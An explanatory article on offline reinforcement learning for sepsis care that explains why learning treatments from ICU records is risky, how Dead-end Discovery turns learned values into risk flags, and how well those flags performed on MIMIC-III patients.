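# Medical dead-end detection and pessimistic offline reinforcement learning for avoiding harmful treatments

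## Why is it risky to learn treatments from hospital records alone?

Offline reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning that derives a decision rule from a fixed set of past records, without trying anything new. In medicine, the records usually come from intensive care, and the rule recommends a treatment at each stage of an illness. Medical dead-end detection and pessimistic offline reinforcement learning are two cautious forms of it. Dead-end detection uses the records to identify patient states from which no treatment can prevent death, and the treatments that lead to those states. Pessimistic methods do recommend treatments, but give lower scores to those that clinicians rarely gave to similar patients. Both address a weakness in the basic method, which chooses the treatment with the best predicted outcome and can go badly wrong when researchers cannot test its predictions on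 patients.

### Sepsis as the running case

Most of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis accounts for more than one in five deaths worldwide, according to *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis* (Brant, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021). In septic shock, its most severe form, intravenous fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality for septic shock above 40 percent.

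Besides treating the infection, clinicians support the circulation mainly with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the blood, and vasopressors such as norepinephrine, which constrict the blood vessels. Traditionally, they set a target for mean arterial pressure (usually 65 mmHg), give fluids until these bring no further improvement, and then start vasopressors if the shock persists. Doctors still disagree about the right balance. Too much fluid can collect in the tissues and harm the organs, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the effect of a given dose on an individual patient as largely unknowable, even though such decisions matter a great deal on average. This uncertainty makes learning from records attractive, because if thousands of clinicians made different choices for similar patients, the outcomes might show which choices were better.

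The usual source of these records is MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers more than 60,000 admissions between 2001 and 2012. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) selected 19,275 sepsis patients from it, with 47 measurements for each, and turned their records into a learning problem in a way that is typical of the field.

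### States, treatments and rewards

Systems that learn treatments from hospital records often cut each patient's stay into four-hour steps. The patient's state at each step is a summary of their condition built from vital signs, laboratory tests and history. Many simplify further by sorting the measurements into a few hundred clusters of similar patients and treating each cluster as one state.

The treatment at each step is a dose of fluids and a dose of vasopressors. Each has five levels, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses physicians gave, which makes a grid of 25 treatments. Brant and colleagues used this grid for patients at 14 Pennsylvania hospitals. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a study of critical-care physicians who received AI advice, also uses a two-dimensional treatment grid. The grid leaves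 out antibiotics, ventilation and everything else a patient may receive, and such omissions can distort what a system learns. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a system whose only decision was when to intubate, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The excess disappeared once the system could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each treatment in each state. The behaviour policy is the one clinicians followed in the records. To compare policies, the system needs a reward, a number that measures how good an outcome is. In the sepsis task, the reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies, commonly +100 and −100. Researchers could reward healthy blood pressure along the way, but it does not reliably go with survival. With a reward only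 at the end, a history may contain up to 20 decisions and only one result, so it is hard to tell which decision helped or hurt.

The Q-value of a treatment in a given state is the expected total future reward of giving it and then following some policy. With a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, a treatment that gives a patient a 60 percent chance of survival has a Q-value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20. A system that knew every Q-value exactly would only have to pick the treatment with the highest one.

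All of this depends on the states being good summaries, and small choices in building them matter a lot. Using the same data and learning algorithm throughout, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and then repeated the process four times with a different random start for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only about 26 percent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to about 14 percent.

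### The records hold only what clinicians chose

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error. A program that plays a video game can make a bad move, lose, and revise its estimate of that move. Hospitals cannot let a program experiment on patients this way. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) cites legal and ethical barriers to trying out courses of treatment on patients, and a recent survey, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), lists the risk of harming a person among the limits on exploration.

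Hospital records show what happened after the treatments clinicians chose, but not what would have happened under the ones they decided against. Clinicians treat the sickest patients most aggressively, and many of those patients die anyway. Unless the state captures how sick a patient was, aggressive treatment will appear to cause the deaths. Even with a perfect measure of sickness, the records would show little about what happens to patients in severe shock without treatment, because almost nobody withholds it from them. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that a system cannot learn that a lack of treatment leads to worse outcomes when the records contain no such histories.

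Gottesman and colleagues saw this result in their learned policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores (a standard measure of organ failure), even though this makes little clinical sense. The records showed high mortality under aggressive treatment and contained almost no examples of the alternative, so an option that clinicians had rarely or never tried was rated above options with known bad outcomes.

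There may be less to learn from hospital records than their size suggests. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained 81 models on data from 33,779 patients to forecast how illness severity would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Models given the fluid and vasopressor doses forecast hardly any better than models without them. Clinicians' doses did vary, since a second set of models had trouble predicting them, but this variation had little detectable relation to the outcomes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might detect one. If they are right about the data, though, much of the difference between estimated Q-values in sepsis could be noise.

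### How a lucky estimate becomes advice

Noise would be a modest problem if a system merely reported its estimates. The trouble starts when it takes the maximum over them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, begins with a guess at every Q-value and adjusts the guesses until they are consistent with one another. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition that the best possible Q-values must satisfy:

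Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the treatment, r(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is taken over all treatments a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less in the sepsis work, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count a little less. Since the sepsis reward comes only at the end, the Q-value of every earlier treatment depends entirely on estimates for later ones.

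Suppose, for example, that in some late state all 25 treatments are equally good, each with a 60 percent chance of survival and so a true Q-value of 20. Clinicians gave five of them to hundreds of patients each, and the average outcomes for those five are close to 20. They gave each of the other 20 treatments to only four patients. The chance that all four patients on a given rare treatment survived is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, and in that case its estimated Q-value is 100. The chance of this happening for at least one of the 20 is about 94 percent. Other rare treatments will have had unlucky patients, but their low estimates don't affect the maximum. Taking the maximum over all 25 estimates then gives the state a value of 100, when its true value is 20.

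Four hours earlier, a treatment that leads to this state should have a Q-value of about 20, but the update gives it nearly 100. It now ranks above an alternative that has a value of 60 and solid evidence of an 80 percent chance of survival. The same error repeats at each earlier step, so a chance result in four patients can change the treatment recommended many hours earlier, in a state where records are plentiful and the estimates look trustworthy.

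One way neural networks make this worse is by generalising from the data to estimate a value for every treatment, including those that nobody gave, for which a table of averages would be blank. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term extrapolation error for the resulting wrong estimates for treatments that are rare or absent in the data. These estimates can be too high or too low, but maximisation turns the errors into persistent overestimates. A system that can still experiment corrects an overestimate when it tries the treatment and gets a disappointing result, but a system limited to old records never gets that correction.

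Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, where they could run the learned policy and measure its performance. In one experiment, two learners used the same algorithm and the same data, but only one controlled the robot while the data was collected. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the data came from an already trained expert. The new learner soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. The second result is worrying for hospital data, where trained professionals also made nearly all of the choices.

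*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an early sepsis system by Raghu and colleagues that used a network modified to reduce overestimation. This correction can limit the error that comes from choosing the treatment with the highest estimated value, but it doesn't add data for combinations of patient condition and treatment that are missing from the records.

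### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on records from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, grouping the patients' conditions into 750 states. They estimated that its recommendations had, on average, a reliably higher value than clinicians' own choices. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doses given happened to match its recommendations.

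A few months later, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) disputed the result in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In most runs of the original analysis, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone also scored better than the clinicians, which is medically implausible. They then built their own version from the records of 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. It recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended target for hours. Jeter and colleagues argued that the algorithm had learned to associate treatment with death, because very sick patients receive treatment and often die, and that scoring policies against old records had obscured this fault. They also objected to the four-hour time steps. Blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within a single step,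 so the record can show normal pressure in a patient who received the drug.

Park and colleagues later restated the criticism in terms of noise, saying that the common treatments for severely ill patients have consistently low rewards, while rarer ones may have high but noisy reward estimates. Jeter and colleagues did not put it that way, but the behaviour they described is much like what Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, had reported the year before.

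Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that Jeter's group had tested a different model on a much smaller set of patients, and that one patient's chart proves little. They said the no-drug policy scored well because it could be scored only on patients who had received no drugs, who were the healthiest. The AI Clinician advised more vasopressor than clinicians gave, so it had not simply learned to withhold treatment. It also could not choose treatments that clinicians had almost never used. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 percent of the time.

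This is a fair answer to the criticism that the system just avoided treating the sick, but it is less reassuring about noise. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, the system recommended a treatment that clinicians had chosen 5 percent of the time or less. The training data average roughly 260 recorded decisions per state, so the estimate for a treatment chosen 5 percent of the time would rest on about 13 decisions. Komorowski and colleagues described the system as nowhere near ready to direct drug doses and called for prospective testing.

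### Avoid the harmful, or distrust the unfamiliar

One response to these problems is to use the records to estimate which treatments to avoid, without recommending which one to give. This is easier than finding the best treatment, which requires knowing how every alternative would have turned out. Knowing that similar patients who received a treatment usually died may be enough to advise against it. Fatemi and colleagues built Dead-end Discovery (DeD) on this idea.

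The other response still aims to recommend treatments but adds pessimism by lowering the estimated value of a treatment when the data contain little evidence about it. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does this with a penalty during training, while support constraints rule out treatments that clinicians rarely or never gave in similar states. Fatemi and colleagues object that such methods tie the policy to existing practice, which may be poor. But their own method also has to estimate Q-values from the same limited records, and they acknowledge that overestimation will make it miss some of the dangers it is meant to find.

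## How can a learned value show that a patient is beyond rescue?

Dead-end Discovery began as a way to help programs learn difficult games. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) looked at tasks in which a program can make a fatal mistake long before the game ends. The program can keep acting, but nothing it does will change the result. The paper called any state after such a mistake a dead-end. In 2021 Fatemi and colleagues applied the idea to hospital records.

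The records don't show when a patient enters such a state, so the method has to infer it from how hospital stays end. It uses a reward that turns the Q-value of a treatment into a probability of death.

### From games to hospital records

*Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application by two of the 2019 authors, illustrates the original problem with a game in which the player has to cross a bridge. Any step sideways leads to a fall that lasts a random number of moves, during which the player's actions have no effect. A program that explores at random nearly always falls before it reaches the far side, so it spends most of its training falling and learns very little from it. Training with standard exploration methods could take millions of attempts on bridges 11 to 15 squares long, while a program using the application's method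 learned to cross a 25-square bridge in fewer than 3,000.

The method limits how often the program may choose a dangerous action. If an action has a 90 percent chance of leading to a dead-end, the program may choose it at most 10 percent of the time. Fatemi and colleagues called this property security. Their 2021 version, treatment security, also counts immediate death. If a treatment leads to death or a dead-end with probability at least λ, the program must choose it with probability at most 1 − λ.

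A limit of this kind makes sense for a program that is exploring, because it must keep trying actions to learn what they do but should try dangerous ones less often. That reason does not apply when the data are fixed and nobody is exploring. In the medical work, the limit instead became a way to judge treatments, with a low limit marking a treatment that clinicians should avoid.

Applying the rule directly requires knowing which states are dead-ends and how likely each treatment is to lead to one. Hospital records don't contain this information, so Fatemi and colleagues looked for a quantity that a standard algorithm can learn from the records and from which the rule follows.

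### Dead-ends and rescue states

Under the 2021 definitions, a stay ends in either death or recovery. A dead-end is a state from which death follows with probability one, whatever clinicians do next. A patient can enter a dead-end many hours before dying, and every state that follows it is also a dead-end.

A rescue state is one from which some sequence of treatments reaches recovery with probability one. A patient cannot leave a dead-end but can leave a rescue state, because recovery is certain only if clinicians choose a right treatment at every later step. One wrong choice may end that certainty.

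Most seriously ill patients are presumably in neither a rescue state nor a dead-end, because even the best possible care would leave their survival uncertain, whether the chance is 80 percent or 2 percent.

### Two sets of values

Fatemi and colleagues set up two learning problems that use the same records, states and treatments and differ only in the reward. In the first, the reward is −1 when the patient dies and 0 at every other step, and the resulting Q-value is Q_D. In the second, the reward is +1 when the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, which gives Q_R. Neither problem discounts future rewards (γ = 1).

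Because future rewards are not discounted, a patient in a dead-end has a value of −1 no matter how many steps remain before death. With a discount factor of 0.9, a patient certain to die on the tenth step from now would have a value of about −0.39, and the certain death would look like a 39 percent risk.

Q_D satisfies the same kind of equation as the ordinary Q-value:

Q_D(s, a) = E[ r_D + max Q_D(s′, a′) ]

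Here r_D is the reward just described, and the average is over the possible next states s′. If the patient dies immediately after a treatment, the reward is −1 and the stay ends. If the patient recovers, the contribution is 0. If the patient enters a dead-end, the immediate reward is 0 but every later treatment has a value of −1. If the patient enters any other state, the immediate reward is 0 and the later value is that of the least dangerous treatment available there.

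Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities gives the central result of the 2021 paper:

−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end, and F_D is the probability that it leads to immediate death. M_D is the probability that the patient enters some other state and dies later despite receiving the best treatment at every remaining step.

A treatment might have a 50 percent chance of leading to a dead-end, a 10 percent chance of causing immediate death, and a 40 percent chance of leading to a state in which the risk of death is 25 percent under the best care.

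| What happens next | Probability | Reward now | Best later value | Contribution to Q_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-end | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Immediate death | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| State with a 25 percent risk | 0.4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | −0.7 |

The treatment's Q_D of −0.7 means that the patient's risk of death is at least 70 percent. The actual risk can be higher because the maximum in the equation assumes the safest choice at every later step. If ordinary care in the third state leads to death half the time, the actual risk is 80 percent. An ordinary mortality predictor, by contrast, estimates the risk under the care that patients usually received, so a high prediction could mean either that the patient is beyond help or that the usual care is bad.

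Fatemi and colleagues call 1 + Q_D the "maximum hope of a positive outcome" and use it as the limit on how often a policy may choose the treatment. In the example, it is 0.3. Treatment security alone would allow up to 0.4, because the combined chance of death or a dead-end at the next step is 0.6. The limit of 0.3 is stricter because it also includes the later deaths in M_D. Since M_D can never be negative, 1 + Q_D can never exceed what security allows, which proves that any policy that keeps within 1 + Q_D is secure.

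If every stay ends in either death or recovery, the new rewards give the usual Q-values on a different scale. The highest achievable chance of recovery is then one minus the lowest achievable chance of death, so Q_R equals 1 + Q_D. The ordinary Q-value, with +100 for survival, −100 for death and no discount, equals 100 + 200 × Q_D. A treatment with a 60 percent chance of survival has an ordinary Q-value of 20 and a Q_D of −0.4. Dead-end Discovery therefore tries to learn the same quantity as a system that recommends treatments, but people use the result differently.

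If both sets of values were exact, Q_R would then be redundant, and Fatemi and colleagues agree that checking it is unnecessary when Q_D and the right threshold are known. They train Q_D and Q_R separately because estimates contain errors, and a state that looks hopeless on both is more likely to be a real dead-end. But the check can only remove flags, so it cannot catch a dead-end that Q_D misses because its estimates are too optimistic.

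### Theorem 1 and the LifeGate grid

Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper establishes the properties that make these values useful. A treatment has a Q_D of exactly −1 if and only if it is certain to lead to death or a dead-end. If every treatment in a state has a Q_D of −1, the state is a dead-end. A single threshold between −1 and 0 separates these treatments from all others in every state. A policy is secure if it never chooses a treatment with probability greater than 1 + Q_D.

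The theorem has matching statements for recovery, but one is hard to use because it applies only to policies that choose each treatment with probability at least Q_R. If one treatment offers a 95 percent chance of recovery and another offers 70 percent, such a policy would have to choose the first at least 95 percent of the time and the second at least 70 percent of the time, which is impossible. Fatemi and colleagues use Q_R only to confirm warnings from Q_D.

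They demonstrate the theorem on LifeGate, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a "life gate" and avoid "death gates". The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. In ordinary squares, it drifts one square to the right with 40 percent probability regardless of its choice, and otherwise moves as intended. Part of the grid is a dead-end zone, where the agent's choices have no effect. There it moves right with 70 percent probability and otherwise stays put, until it reaches a death gate. The agent sees only its position and gets no signal that it has entered the zone.

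Under these rules, a value of −1 spreads backwards from a death gate. In the last square before the gate, the value V satisfies V = 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × V. The only solution is V = −1, so the random delay does not change the value. The same equation then holds for the next square to the left, and so on through the zone.

Just outside the zone, the choice of move still matters. In an ordinary square with the dead-end zone immediately to its right, moving right takes the agent into the zone whether or not it drifts, so Q_D is −1 and the limit on that choice is zero. Moving left still carries a 40 percent chance of drifting into the zone. If the square on the left has a 25 percent risk of death under the best play, Q_D for moving left is −(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or −0.55. The agent is in serious danger but not yet in a dead-end, and the values show which move could keep it out.

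Fatemi and colleagues stopped training before the values had fully settled. Thresholds of −0.7 for the death values and 0.7 for the recovery values still separated most dead-end squares from the rest. Some squares in the top row of the zone failed the test because of learning errors. They also suggest a threshold of −0.2 as an early warning while escape is still possible.

LifeGate is a favourable test because it has a modest number of squares, the program stores a separate value for each, and it can explore the grid itself. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the distributional version, DistDeD, reports that even on this task the original method overestimated the safety of moves near the dead-end zone and raised a flag only once the agent was well inside it.

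### What a secure policy may still do

The rule provides less protection than the word "secure" suggests. Suppose two treatments have lowest achievable risks of death of 30 percent and 5 percent. The rule limits the probability of choosing them to 0.70 and 0.95, respectively. A policy that gives the more dangerous treatment to 70 percent of patients and the safer one to the rest respects both limits, but its patients face an average risk of 22.5 percent, compared with 5 percent if all of them received the safer treatment.

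The rule can also forbid the best policy. It limits the probability of giving the treatment with the 5 percent risk to 0.95, so a policy that follows the rule must give the more dangerous treatment to at least one patient in 20. That would be absurd for a doctor, though it is reasonable for a program that has to keep exploring.

Adding treatments makes the guarantee even weaker, because the rule limits each treatment separately without comparing it to the others. Suppose there are three options, one with no risk and two with a 50 percent risk each. The limit for each risky treatment is 0.5, so a policy can stay within every limit by choosing each risky treatment half the time and never giving the safe one.

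At the other extreme, the rule may be impossible to follow. In a true dead-end, every treatment has a limit of zero, but a policy's probabilities must add up to one. The slides for *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* exclude this case by requiring that at least one action have a value other than −1. This requirement is not quite enough, because if one treatment has a 10 percent chance of saving the patient and the others have none, the limits add up to 0.1 and no policy can respect them. The obvious decision is to give the one treatment that might work, but the rule allows it at most 10 percent of the time. Fatemi and colleagues concede on their 2021 poster that one cannot secure all policies.

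The 2019 work had a practical way around this. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri describe a secured random walk, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to 1 + Q_D, or at random when every action has a value of −1. For the treatments with risks of 30 and 5 percent, it would choose the more dangerous one about 42 percent of the time. It stays within the limits only when the limits add up to at least one. If one treatment offers a 10 percent chance of avoiding a dead end and the rest offer none, it always chooses that treatment, which is sensible but exceeds the treatment's 10 percent limit.

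Q_D can still be useful, because all of these problems come from turning a risk into a limit on the probability of choosing a treatment. A clinician who saw the two risks side by side would choose the treatment with the lower one. Fatemi and colleagues do not propose choosing treatments at random. They describe their flags as an aid to doctors and warn against using them as a strict rule for whether to treat. The formal guarantee therefore adds little to the protection that the risk estimates provide if they are accurate.

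### How close to certain is certain?

Theorem 1 establishes that a threshold separates hopeless treatments from the rest, but it does not give the threshold's value. The proof places the threshold just beyond the largest risk among treatments that are not hopeless. If some rare patient has one chance in a thousand of survival, the threshold has to lie between −0.999 and −1. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that it might be very close to −1. The proof also requires that a largest risk exist, which is always true when the number of states is finite. Patients' conditions vary continuously, however, so the risks of treatments that are not hopeless could approach 100 percent and leave no gap for a threshold.

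No estimate from hospital records can be precise enough to show with certainty that a patient is beyond rescue. Even if every recorded patient who received a certain treatment in a certain state died, it would take 59 such deaths to rule out a 5 percent chance of survival with 95 percent confidence. A state is a dead-end only if every treatment fails, so testing the full grid of 25 treatments would take nearly 1,500 records of patients in that state, spread evenly across treatments that clinicians may never have used there. The AI Clinician had an average of about 260 recorded decisions per state. An algorithm can need less data if it recognises that patients moved into states it already rates as hopeless, but it must first establish that those states are hopeless.

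In practice, researchers have to choose a threshold well above −1. On hospital data, Fatemi and colleagues used −0.25 for their most serious flag. Taken literally, that value means a 25 percent risk of death under the best care, which is grave but far from a dead-end.

### When the values are wrong

The estimates will contain errors, but the policy remains secure if a treatment's value is estimated too low, because the treatment then looks more dangerous than it is and its limit becomes stricter. Overestimates can loosen the limit beyond what security allows.

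Proposition 1 in the 2021 appendix states that the guarantee still holds with imperfect values under three assumptions. The values for true dead-ends must be exactly −1, no value may be above zero, and each remaining value must be no higher than the result of applying the equation for Q_D to the estimates for the next states.

The earlier example shows that some errors in the learned values don't violate security. If the algorithm wrongly treats the state with the 25 percent risk as perfectly safe, the treatment's Q_D is −0.6 and its limit is 0.4, which is exactly what security allows. If the algorithm instead underestimates the danger of the dead-end and gives it a value of −0.6, the treatment's Q_D becomes −(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1), or −0.5. The limit then rises to 0.5, so the policy could choose the treatment more often than security allows.

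Fatemi and colleagues also work out how much protection remains in such cases. If the values of dead-ends reach only −(1 − ε), the probability that the policy chooses a risky treatment is guaranteed to be at most 1 − (1 − ε)λ. With ε at 0.4 and λ at 0.6, this limit is 0.64 instead of the 0.40 it should be. They suggest compensating with stricter thresholds, but choosing these well requires knowing the size of the error.

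### Starting from innocence or guilt

The learned values depend heavily on what the algorithm assumes about treatments it has never seen. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri start all values at 0, which they call a "presumption of innocence", so every action looks safe until the program tries it and fails. This works well in a game, because if the program wrongly rates an action as safe, it will eventually try that action and correct the value.

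With fixed records, the same assumption can hide a dead-end completely. Suppose clinicians tried five of the 25 treatments in a hopeless state and every patient died. With enough training, those five treatments reach a value of −1, but the other 20 stay at 0. The equation takes the maximum, which is 0, so the state looks safe and the method doesn't flag treatments that lead to it. Taking the maximum also lets a few lucky patients inflate an ordinary Q-value, but here a single untried treatment is enough to cause the error.

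Starting every value at −1 is a crude form of pessimism and has the opposite effect. A true dead-end has the correct value from the beginning, and the assumptions of Proposition 1 hold if the program stores a separate value for every state and treatment. But any treatment that clinicians never gave in a state also keeps its value of −1, as if it were fatal. The algorithm will still classify the state as a dead-end even if one of the 20 untried treatments would have saved the patients. A value of −1 then means only that nothing clinicians tried in that state has worked, which is weaker than the definition of a dead-end.

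According to the appendix, the true value of any policy, even one that is not the best, satisfies the assumption about the remaining values. An analyst could therefore also keep the guarantee by estimating the risk of death under clinicians' actual later choices, which avoids the maximum. The limits would be stricter than necessary, but untried treatments could no longer make a hopeless state look safe. However, the values would become ordinary mortality predictions, which do not distinguish a hopeless patient from a badly treated one. A value of −1 would show only that patients who received the usual care died.

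Neural networks estimate the values of unseen treatments from similar cases instead of keeping their starting values. Fatemi and colleagues recommend clipping the outputs to between −1 and 0, which satisfies one of the assumptions. They note that the assumption about the remaining values may fail with a network, and that any overestimate breaks it. These algorithms usually err by overestimating, so the guarantee is weakest in the setting where hospitals would use it. The check with Q_R does not help, because Q_R also tends to be too high and will make the same patients look more treatable.

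### Is avoidance an exponentially smaller problem?

Fatemi and colleagues claim that finding Q_D or Q_R is an "exponentially smaller problem" than finding the best treatments. They argue that because a dead-end leads only to other dead-ends or to death, the algorithm can learn its value without knowing anything about the rest of the patient population. To find the best treatment, the algorithm would have to consider every possible sequence of treatments, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 25 treatments and 18 four-hour steps, there are more than 10²⁵ sequences.

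The appendix makes this claim only for a program that stores a separate value for every state and treatment and starts every value at −1. The main text states the claim without those conditions, although the hospital system used neural networks.

Even under those conditions, the comparison overstates the advantage of learning only what to avoid. Q-learning stores one value per state and treatment rather than going through every sequence, so 750 states and 25 treatments require 18,750 values whether the reward marks deaths or ranks treatments. An exact Q_D would also identify the best treatment for survival, which is the one with the value closest to zero, so solving the avoidance problem exactly would solve the treatment problem too.

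The remaining claim is that security requires accurate values only for dead-ends and permits pessimism everywhere else. But if all values start at −1, the algorithm meets this requirement before it sees any patient data, because a table filled with −1 satisfies every assumption of Proposition 1. That table also sets a limit of zero on every treatment for every patient. The hard part is learning which treatments are not fatal, which requires records of patients who survived. As the algorithm has to avoid more false alarms, its task becomes more like the one it was supposed to replace.

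The simpler argument for avoidance is stronger. Warning against one treatment does not require fully ranking the others. How much less data this needs depends on the size of the survival differences and on whether the state reflects how sick the patients were.

### Feasible and catastrophic actions

Irpan, Rao and colleagues presented a closely related idea in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019), which appeared in the same year as the first dead-end paper. They studied tasks that end in either success or failure, such as a robot arm trying to pick up an object. They call an action feasible in a given state if the best possible policy still has some chance of success after it, and catastrophic if that policy has none. A state is catastrophic if every action available in it is catastrophic.

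For a patient, what Irpan and colleagues call a "catastrophic" state is a dead-end. Their "feasible" label covers every other state, from that of a patient who will certainly recover with the right care to that of one with a chance in a thousand, so the labels don't single out rescue states. Fatemi and colleagues stress this difference, and also that Irpan's group never used the labels to warn against particular actions. Fatemi and colleagues also describe their own value function as inherently different, which overstates the difference. Irpan and colleagues also use no discount and give a reward of 1 for success, so an exact Q-value in their tasks is the same as Q_R.

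Irpan and colleagues, however, wanted to rank finished policies without running them. They proved that a policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − T(ε + c), where T is the number of steps, ε is the average chance per step that the policy makes its first catastrophic choice, and c is the largest chance that a feasible action leads to a catastrophic state through bad luck. With 18 steps, ε at 0.01 and c at 0.02, the policy succeeds at least 46 percent of the time. If c rises to 0.05, the bound falls to −8 percent, which is uninformative because no probability is below zero. Since c is the worst case over all states, one group of very sick patients could make the bound uninformative for all patients. Fatemi and colleagues object more generally that the bound becomes trivial for long tasks with much randomness, and intensive care is such a task.

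To estimate ε, Irpan and colleagues had to use records that, like hospital data, contain definite examples of feasible actions but none of catastrophic ones. Every action in a successful attempt must have been feasible. After a failed attempt, any of the actions may have been the catastrophic one, or all of them may have been feasible and the attempt unlucky. They therefore compared the average Q-value of actions in successful attempts with the average over all attempts. A good set of Q-values should show a clear gap between the two averages.

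Ranking systems by this gap worked well on a real robot. The test used 4,000 recorded attempts to score 15 grasping systems, whose true success rates ranged from 17 to 91 percent. The ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ranking, while the best of the older measures reached 0.50. The correlation was much weaker in a simple decision game, especially when random moves often replaced the program's choices. It was 0.51 with no random moves, 0.39 when 40 percent of moves were random, and 0.20 or lower when 60 percent or more were random.

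Dead-end Discovery learns without labels showing which treatment in a fatal stay was the mistake. It assigns −1 to each death and propagates that value back through the patient's earlier states, while records of survivors who passed through the same states move their values towards zero. A state's value stays near −1 only if almost every recorded patient who reached it died. The algorithm cannot tell whether those patients were beyond rescue or whether clinicians never tried the treatment that would have saved them.

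## What did dead-end detection find in intensive-care records?

Fatemi and colleagues tested Dead-end Discovery on 19,611 adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. They concluded that dead-ends exist in real clinical data and that the method identified some patients in dead-ends as early as 48 hours before death. It also flagged about 12 percent of the treatments being given 24 hours before a patient's death. Interpreting these results depends on what counts as a flag and how many patients each percentage is based on.

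### From charts to flags

Each record covered at most 72 hours in four-hour steps, with 44 measurements per step and the usual grid of 25 treatments. Fatemi and colleagues trained the system on 75 percent of the patients, adjusted it using 5 percent and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. The test group contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived.

The system has three neural networks. The first compresses everything recorded so far, including the last treatment, into 64 numbers that serve as the patient's state. It learns by predicting the next set of measurements. The D-network takes those 64 numbers and estimates Q_D for each of the 25 treatments, and the R-network does the same for Q_R.

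A random sample of steps contains very few deaths, so Fatemi and colleagues added two final steps from fatal stays to every 62 steps drawn from the full data. This gives the networks more deaths to learn from, but it also overstates how common death was and pushes the values towards −1. Overestimation pushes them up, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, so the outputs are better read as risk scores than as probabilities.

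A treatment gets a red flag if its Q_D is −0.25 or lower and its Q_R is 0.75 or lower. The looser yellow flag uses thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85. To flag a state, Fatemi and colleagues used the median of the 25 treatments' values instead of the maximum, so that one inflated value could not keep a dangerous state from being flagged. A state therefore meets the D-network's red threshold when at least 13 treatments have a Q_D of −0.25 or lower, even if the other 12 look harmless.

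Even the red threshold corresponds to only a 25 percent risk of death, in a group of patients of whom 9.6 percent died. A patient exactly at that threshold would therefore be more likely to survive than to die. MIT's *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, a public account of the work, describes a dead end as the point when the patient "will most likely die no matter what treatment is used". That description is looser than the formal definition, but a patient at the red threshold still doesn't meet it. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading red flags as exact mathematical dead-ends.

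The researchers used histograms of the values to choose the thresholds that best separated patients who died from those who survived. The published histograms show the test patients, so the error rates are probably somewhat lower than they would be for new patients.

### What the flags caught

These are the percentages of patients with a red flag from both networks, counting back from the end of the record:

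| Hours before end | Treatment flagged, died | Treatment flagged, survived | State flagged, died | State flagged, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 48 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 12.8 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 13.4 | 0.6 | 17.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.3 |

Flags became steadily more common as death approached and stayed rare among survivors. But most patients who died had no red flag even four hours before death, and only about 40 percent had either a red or a yellow flag at that point.

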